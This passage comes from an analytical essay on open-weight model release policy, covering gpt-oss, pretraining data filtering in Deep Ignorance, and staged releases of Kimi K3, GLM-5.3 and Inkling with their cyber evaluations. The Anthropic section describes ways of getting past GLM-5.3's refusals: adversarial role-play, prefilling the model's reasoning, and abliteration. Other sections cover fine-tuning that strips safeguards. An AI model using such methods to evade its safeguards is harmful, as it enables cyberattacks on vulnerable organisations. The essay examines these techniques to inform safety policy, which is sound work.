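The review was also narrow. OpenAI considered only proposals it could carry out in 14 working days. The reviewers worked from an early draft with results for o4-mini, another OpenAI model. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights. It signed a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR removed one reference at OpenAI's request but says its conclusions did not change. The review still provided more outside scrutiny than the GPT-2 partners had given the 2019 release decision, since METR could say publicly which of its requests OpenAI had not met.

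### When every release raises the baseline

OpenAI's second question was about marginal risk, and the answer changed during testing. SecureBio compared the altered gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, then the strongest open model, and found gpt-oss generally better. After Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out, OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the field. The new releases lowered the estimated marginal risk without making gpt-oss any safer. Had OpenAI published gpt-oss in June as planned, the same comparison would have suggested a higher marginal risk.

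A series of such comparisons can justify releasing almost any model. Suppose a test of dangerous ability runs from 0 to 100, and the highest-scoring open model gets 20. Every developer publishes a model only if it scores no more than three points above the highest-scoring one already public.

| Release | Best public score before | New model's score | Rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 20 | 23 | 3 |
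| 5th | 32 | 35 | 15 |
| 8th | 41 | 44 | 24 |
| 10th | 47 | 50 | 30 |

All ten developers can truthfully report a small step. If five companies each publish twice a year and each release adds three points, the score goes from 20 to 50 in a year. The developers may not notice the steps, because some of OpenAI's tests had margins of error several points wide, too wide to detect a rise that small.

Wallace and colleagues warn that developers should also consider absolute risk, because a series of releases could otherwise reach high or critical levels without any clear jump. Their first question addresses absolute risk, since "High" is meant to be a fixed level. With a fixed limit of 45 in the example, the ninth model would fail at 47, even though it is only three points better than the eighth.

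The developer of the ninth model can reasonably reply that anyone it turns away can download the eighth, so holding back prevents very little harm and deprives researchers and small companies of a better model. This is often right for a single decision. It fails if the three points are the ones that matter, for instance because they take a novice from a procedure that doesn't work to one that does.

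It also leaves out the effect on the next developer, whose baseline will now be 47 instead of 44. Suppose one of the five companies stops publishing. The other four together make eight releases a year, so the score reaches 50 after 15 months instead of 12. If all five stop at the limit, the delay lasts as long as their agreement does. The example assumes that the rule is holding the companies back. If they are publishing as fast as they can improve their models, one company's restraint may gain no time.

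So the second question can justify a release only when the first has a firm answer. OpenAI asked both, which is better than relying on the comparison alone. But nobody outside the company can see the limit, so it could rise along with the baseline without their knowing.

### Filtering what the model reads

If further training can undo a model's refusals, a developer might do better to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which came out in the same month as gpt-oss. They worked mainly at EleutherAI, which had published GPT-J, and the UK AI Security Institute.

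They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One model read everything. For the others, they first removed documents connected with biological threats:

1. A program searched every document for terms from a list drawn up from 24,453 specialist papers. More than nine in ten documents had too few of these terms to need a second look.
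2. Under the strict filter, the program discarded all the rest, which came to 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage.
3. Under the milder filter, a small language model reviewed the suspect documents in the final stage and let the harmless ones through, so that only about 5% went.

The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

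O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models with a public set of questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model could get 46% of the original questions right by always picking the longest answer, so they removed the ones that other models could guess without seeing the question. They also ran a second version that did not show the model a list of answers to compare. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, but did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge and common sense.

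The researchers then attacked their own models by training them on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps, each of which adjusts the weights once after a small batch of text. After about 300 million tokens of this training, the filtered models still had much less knowledge of the subject than the unfiltered model. Safeguards added after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps. One failed even when the researchers trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. A company adapting a model for its own business could therefore remove such a safeguard by accident.

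The result has limits that matter for release decisions. The filtered models still answered questions about dangerous material well when given a passage containing the answer. Adding a second safeguard, which scrambles the model's internal processing of such material, prevented this. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

Filtering also seems to work better on precise facts that appear in few documents than on toxic language or a willingness to help with crimes, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding deliberately false biology to the training data, but found no convincing benefit. Their models were small and performed well below the best models of that size, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from working in a laboratory.

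### Why the filter on gpt-oss did less

OpenAI had filtered its data too. It reused a filter from GPT-4o and roughly halved the text from several biology collections. To see whether the halving had worked, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had similar general ability and had been trained on the full amount. Once neither model refused, the two did about equally well in biology.

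The most likely explanation is that half of a large collection still covers most of the subject, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly all the data that matched their list. Gpt-oss was also a far larger model. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work but may depend on the details, and they complain that developers rarely say how much data they removed. Without those figures, outsiders can learn very little from a model card's statement that data was filtered.

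Filtering also does little while an equally good unfiltered model is public, because someone who wants biological knowledge can use the unfiltered one. Many hobbyists similarly kept using Stable Diffusion 1.5 after Stability AI filtered version 2.

### Safeguards in 2026

A year later, no known safeguard reliably withstood determined retraining. Casper and colleagues report that inventors of such methods often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other researchers attack the same methods, the best withstand several hundred training steps. Those that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

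Even thousands of steps may be a low barrier, since Casper and colleagues note that such an attack could take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The data may be the expensive part. The biology questions and papers that O'Brien and colleagues used belong to a larger collection, also covering other fields, that cost more than $200,000 to make. Dangerous material might be harder to assemble. Nobody has established how much protection the difficulty of getting data provides, and once one person has assembled a dataset, others could copy it as easily as they copy weights.

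Casper and colleagues also consider ways to let people use a model before its full release. A developer could put part of the model on the user's machine, keep the rest on its own servers, and monitor how people use it. But users may be able to reconstruct the missing part if it is small, and the constant traffic between the machines slows the model down. Encrypting the weights so that they work only with the developer's help is practical for models with tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than gpt-oss has.

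Developers could already test altered versions of their models, but few report doing so. To the knowledge of Casper and colleagues, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had published results of hostile fine-tuning done before release. Other developers may run such tests privately. OpenAI's test used expert data and its best training tools, which a small laboratory might not have, but a test with fewer resources would at least show what a similarly limited attacker could do. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tests, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that look good in a report but fail as soon as someone retrains the model.

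## Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Inkling: publishing weights near the frontier

OpenAI tested gpt-oss privately and then released it in one step. In 2026 several developers instead first offered hosted access to powerful models, then published the weights days or weeks later. During that interval, outsiders can test a model before anyone can copy its weights, and the developer can still decide not to publish them.

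| Model | First access in 2026 | Weights public | Interval | Known use of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 15 July | 15 July | None | Tests came before the launch |
| Inkling-Small | 15 July, as a preview | By 31 July | At most 16 days | Testing |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 26 or 27 July | 10 or 11 days | No safety reason given, but two governments tested it |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August, for selected partners | 25 August | 11 days | Safety testing with partners |

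The French company Mistral planned a longer interval between previewing Large 4 and releasing its weights. It offered a preview on 6 October, and the weights were reportedly due on 27 October.

### What the intervals were for

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, put its 2.8-trillion-parameter model Kimi K3 online and promised to release the weights by 27 July. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a countdown page on Hugging Face, advertised the model's design and offered an email alert for the release, but didn't mention safety tests. TechNode (2026) expected a technical report on the model's training and evaluations to accompany the weights, so Moonshot may have needed the time to finish its documentation. The newsletter Roo says the weights arrived on 26 July, a day early.

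Moonshot also had a commercial reason to release the weights soon. Three days after the launch, it stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Once the weights were public, other companies could serve the customers Moonshot had no capacity for.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the hosted model and published their results on 23 July, about four days before the weights were due. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a second test, on 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, K3 never gained full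 control of the target, while the best models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

Moonshot had little reason to hold K3 back based on these results, since it was far behind models already available through hosted services. But the results also showed that K3 would be more capable of such attacks than any model people could already download. The strongest open-weight model until then, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, had reached only step 11. K3 completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. Moonshot's hosting setup allowed the testers to run only some of their usual tests, so the comparison is less complete than those for other models.

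Z.ai (Zhipu AI) cited safety as its reason for delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights. It had trained the model to find software flaws by having it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and at first gave access only to selected security partners. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told reporters Baptista and Chen that he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

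Z.ai had set itself a two-week deadline, and noze's *GLM-5.3* reports that it published the weights three days early. Z.ai timed the release without waiting for defenders to be ready. Eleven days is very short for repairing flaws that a model has helped to find, since Project Zero gives vendors 90 days, though the partners may have found nothing serious.

Z.ai had also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training is in the weights.

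Thinking Machines, a start-up led by Mira Murati, tested Inkling beforehand and published its full weights on the day it announced the model. It held back the lighter version, Inkling-Small, until it had finished testing that too, as Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported. The time between announcement and release is therefore a poor measure of a developer's caution. A company can test a model before announcing it, and it can also wait two weeks to release the weights for marketing or engineering reasons.

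### Thinking Machines' two questions

On 31 July Thinking Machines published *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), a policy for future releases. It argues that strong open models keep knowledge of how to train and run AI from being concentrated in a few laboratories, and let outsiders inspect and revise a developer's choices. It also accepts that a release is irreversible and that nobody knows whether models with advanced hacking skills would help defenders or attackers more. It concludes that publishing weights indiscriminately is unsafe, and sets two questions for the company to answer before each release.

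The question "Is the model safe?" covers which harmful tasks a model can complete, how easily people can get it to do them, and what happens once someone removes its guardrails. Thinking Machines also asks whether developers can reduce a model's dangerous specialist knowledge without making it less capable in general, which it treats as an open research question. The *Deep Ignorance* experiments had some success doing this for biology. Hacking ability looks harder to remove on its own, because it relies on the same programming skill that customers want.

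"Is the ecosystem ready?" concerns how well everyone else can defend themselves. A hospital or a bank is ready if it can patch its systems early or catch an attack in progress. Researchers add further protection by building AI tools that strengthen defences on a large scale. An unchanged model could therefore be too dangerous to publish one year and acceptable the next.

Defenders need to work with a capable model to prepare for it, but each new group with access brings more potential abusers. Thinking Machines proposes to widen access in stages, through a monitored API, fine-tuning on the developer's own machines, and access for vetted defenders. At each stage, the developer would choose the most open option that the evidence supports and use what it learns to decide on the next. The company says the stages must move quickly because lessons from an old model soon lose their value.

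This policy offers a clearer rationale for staged release than OpenAI had in 2019, because it specifies what the delay is for. Hosted fine-tuning is a useful middle step because it lets researchers and businesses adapt the model while the developer sees the training data and can refuse dangerous jobs. According to Fortune (2026), Thinking Machines earns its revenue from Tinker, a tool for fine-tuning models, and was not trying to make money from Inkling itself. A free model brings customers to Tinker, and so would a stage in which Tinker was the only way to adapt a model. The company would therefore profit from both stages, though that doesn't make the policy wrong.

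The policy has no threshold for either question. Readiness is especially hard to measure. A developer could count how many important programs have received patches, or how quickly companies install them, but Thinking Machines doesn't commit to any such figure, so two developers could apply the policy to the same model and reach opposite decisions.

### How the company judged Inkling

Thinking Machines tested both versions of Inkling in three ways. Its own staff measured the model's knowledge of weapons and hacking and its ability to apply that knowledge. They also tried direct requests for harmful content, and paired harmful prompts with innocent ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and sound. Four outside organisations then tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for help with weapons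 and hacking, and Apollo Research for behaviour such as scheming and sabotage. The company also fine-tuned the model to see how dangerous it could become, as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss.

In the internal tests, both versions performed similarly to other open-weight models. Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what those models already posed.

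Most of this assessment concerned marginal risk, although the policy's first question is what a model can do in absolute terms. Thinking Machines acknowledged that matching existing models was "important but not sufficient", and considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make dangerous abilities easier to use. But it mainly compared Inkling with other open models, a baseline that had already risen during the tests of gpt-oss. GLM-5.3 raised it again for hacking six weeks after Inkling came out.

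### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

Anthropic, which keeps its Claude models' weights private, published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without help. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, in a scheme called Project Glasswing.

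Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, describes the experiments, which took place in isolated environments:

- On ExploitBench, the set of Chrome flaws that the two governments had used for K3, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts. Mythos Preview did so in 56.
- On 100 tasks from an internal Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program's execution in four. GLM-5.2 and the older Claude Opus 4.6 had failed on those tasks.
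- Researchers used the model to look for unknown flaws. In one session it found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that could read any file on the computer of someone who visited a malicious page.
- The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash received public information about two known flaws and chained them into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of computing, and cost $20.40.

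The difference between 50 and 56 successes in 410 attempts could be due to chance. The benchmark has 41 tasks, probably attempted ten times each, and luck on a few tasks could move the totals by more than six. Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* that Mythos Preview succeeded on 6% of the internal tasks, a lead of two tasks. Both benchmarks support the claim that the two models are close at building exploits, but neither shows which is better. The sessions with researchers show that the model could help experts find real flaws, but not what someone without those experts' judgment would achieve.

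Anthropic then tried three ways to get around GLM-5.3's refusals. Telling the model that it was playing an adversarial autonomous agent worked 64% of the time. Writing the opening of the model's private reasoning for it, so that it continued as though it had already agreed, worked 92% of the time. The third method was abliteration, in which a programmer compares the model's internal activity on requests it refuses and requests it accepts, finds the pattern associated with refusing, and removes it from the weights. Afterwards GLM-5.3 refused 6% of harmful requests and could still do most of its normal work.

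Fasano and colleagues say that these attacks did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models. This contrast mostly reflects the difference between hosted and downloadable models, since nobody outside Anthropic has the weights needed to abliterate Claude. As released, GLM-5.3 refused about as often as Anthropic's models did, according to Tom's Hardware. Z.ai could probably have made the role-playing trick harder to carry out.

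### Replies and interests

Anthropic has an obvious interest in the conclusion. It sells access to closed models, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and competes with a model that anyone can download for free. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Anthropic released two new models within days of its chief executive calling for a slower pace. These interests are a reason to check the measurements and to be careful about the policy Anthropic draws from them.

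Other testers broadly confirmed the measurements. CAISI published its assessment twelve days before Anthropic did. It called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems, as The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports. CAISI isn't disinterested either, because it belongs to a government that sees China as a rival, but it doesn't sell models.

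Irregular, an AI security research firm, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, and it refused nothing. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a separate assessment with somewhat different tests. Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to. This could inflate its score on any benchmark built from published flaws, because it could recall an existing exploit instead of devising one. Memorization can't explain the previously unknown flaws that Anthropic's researchers reported. Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Irregular's findings.

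Z.ai's own figures, reported by KrASIA, put GLM-5.3 well behind Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 at building exploits, with scores of 54.4% and 78.0%. The two models were nearly level at finding known flaws, where GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview therefore shows that an open model had caught up with a closed model from April, not with the best closed model of August.

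Nathan Lambert, whose list of open models appeared earlier, made the most direct objection. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that Lambert wrote on 6 October, more than a month after the release, that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, and that this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against predictions of immediate disaster. It is weaker evidence about the longer run, because victims often need months to discover a break-in and six weeks is little time for criminals to build the model into their tools. Running GLM-5.3 at a useful speed takes a great deal of computing power, as Tom's Hardware notes, which excludes most hobbyists but not a criminal group that can rent processors.

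Open weights also help defenders, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. When Hugging Face investigated a breach in 2026, closed models refused to help, so it used open ones. An investigator has to ask about malicious code and stolen passwords, and those requests can look like an attacker's. Vetted access could solve the problem for firms that have applied in advance, but a company may not have time to apply during an incident. The case shows that some defenders need a model that no supplier can switch off, though not that they need one as capable as GLM-5.3.

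An industry letter argued for open weights that July. Supporters of openness have money at stake, as Anthropic does. Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models, Thinking Machines sells fine-tuning, and Moonshot had more customers than it could serve. On the other side, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 within days by warning about open models with such cybersecurity skills. OpenAI, like Anthropic, earns its money mainly from hosted models, so a rule would affect the main participants on both sides.

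### How far open models lag behind

The delay that matters for public safety is how long open models take to match the abilities of capable closed ones. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated this delay at four to seven months for cyber abilities, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

AISI matched each open model to the closed model that performed most like it and counted the months between their releases. The first of its two kinds of test was a set of 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The tasks ranged from work a data analyst could manage to work that needs more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a gap of four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

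The second kind of test simulated attacks on whole networks. It included the 32-step exercise that AISI later used for K3, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a gap of nearly seven months. AISI trusts this figure less because it has fewer such exercises. It also can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The simulated networks have no active defenders, so neither kind of test shows how the models would do against a well-protected company.

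| Open model | Evidence | Similar closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | AISI's short tasks | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | AISI's network attack | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Nearly 7 months |
| GLM-5.3, weights in August 2026 | Anthropic's exploit tests | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 4 to 5 months |

The last row matters because AISI had warned that its estimate might not hold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April, had brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had measured, and it didn't know whether open developers could repeat them as quickly. Z.ai did so for building exploits, but GLM-5.3 still seems further behind on long attacks, judging by Irregular's results. That fits the larger gap AISI found on its network exercise.

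The months in the table are a fair estimate of the time gained by withholding weights, with some qualifications. If Anthropic had published the weights of Opus 4.6 in February, the gap for that level of ability would have been zero. But the gap of four to seven months depends on all the leading developers withholding at once, so no single company can take credit for it. If Anthropic had kept its weights private and OpenAI had published the weights of an equally capable model in March, Anthropic's restraint would have gained one month.

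The figure may also understate the delay. AISI counts from the day a closed model was released, but its developer may have finished it and decided to withhold the weights weeks earlier. If leading developers published their weights, rivals could also build on them, so later open models would arrive sooner.

Z.ai's eleven-day delay added less than a tenth to the four-month gap. The delay was still useful, because neither K3 nor any other open model could replace GLM-5.3 for an attacker in the second half of August.

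A gap measured in months also does not reflect differences in price. At the developers' advertised rates, a full run of the network exercise cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. On short tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker who wants to try thousands of targets may prefer a cheaper model that is half a year behind.

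Four months is enough time to make progress against software flaws, unlike fake nudes or cloned voices, because vendors can repair software. Fasano and colleagues say that the defenders in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. If vendors worked at the pace that Project Zero used to require, they could patch many of these before the release of an open model that could also find them. Users would then have to install the patches, which hospitals and small firms tend to do slowly. The number of vulnerabilities still open on real machines on 25 August would therefore be a better measure of what the delay achieved than the number found, which measures effort.

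### Government positions

The US government has generally supported open weights. In 2024 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency recommended monitoring the risks of open models and building the capacity to act on them, but not restricting the models yet. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 let developers decide whether to publish and called for a supportive environment for open models, partly so that American ones would become the standard abroad. It also told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and CAISI has since evaluated GLM-5.2, K3 and GLM-5.3.

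That position came under strain in June 2026. GLM-5.2 had already come out that month when leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned on 22 June that AI could dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure the risk were slowing preparations.

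Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, argued that GLM-5.2 was what American export controls were meant to prevent: a free Chinese model that matched one of America's most restricted systems at finding flaws. That parity came only from targeted tests of finding vulnerabilities. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put the model's overall cyber abilities level with Opus 4.6. American policy faces the same difficulty at either level. The government can restrict what its own companies publish or sell abroad and limit exports of the chips that Chinese developers need, but it has no practical way to recall a Chinese model that people in America and elsewhere have already downloaded.

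China's government promotes open models as industrial policy. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 supports open-source communities and encourages universities to give students credit for contributing to them. The state therefore rewards publication, and a company that delays a release for safety reasons, as Z.ai did, loses some of the attention and adoption that the policy encourages. Wagner saw Z.ai's decision to delay as a sign that open-weight risk management in China was becoming more sophisticated.

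Britain has concentrated on preparing defenders. AISI recognises that open weights let people keep data private, adapt a model and study it, but it calls the release of a highly cyber-capable model a persistent and irreversible risk. In its July analysis, it points to a combination of partial measures in training, safeguards, auditing and access, and doesn't propose a ban. The National Cyber Security Centre urges organisations to improve their basic security and use AI in their defences.
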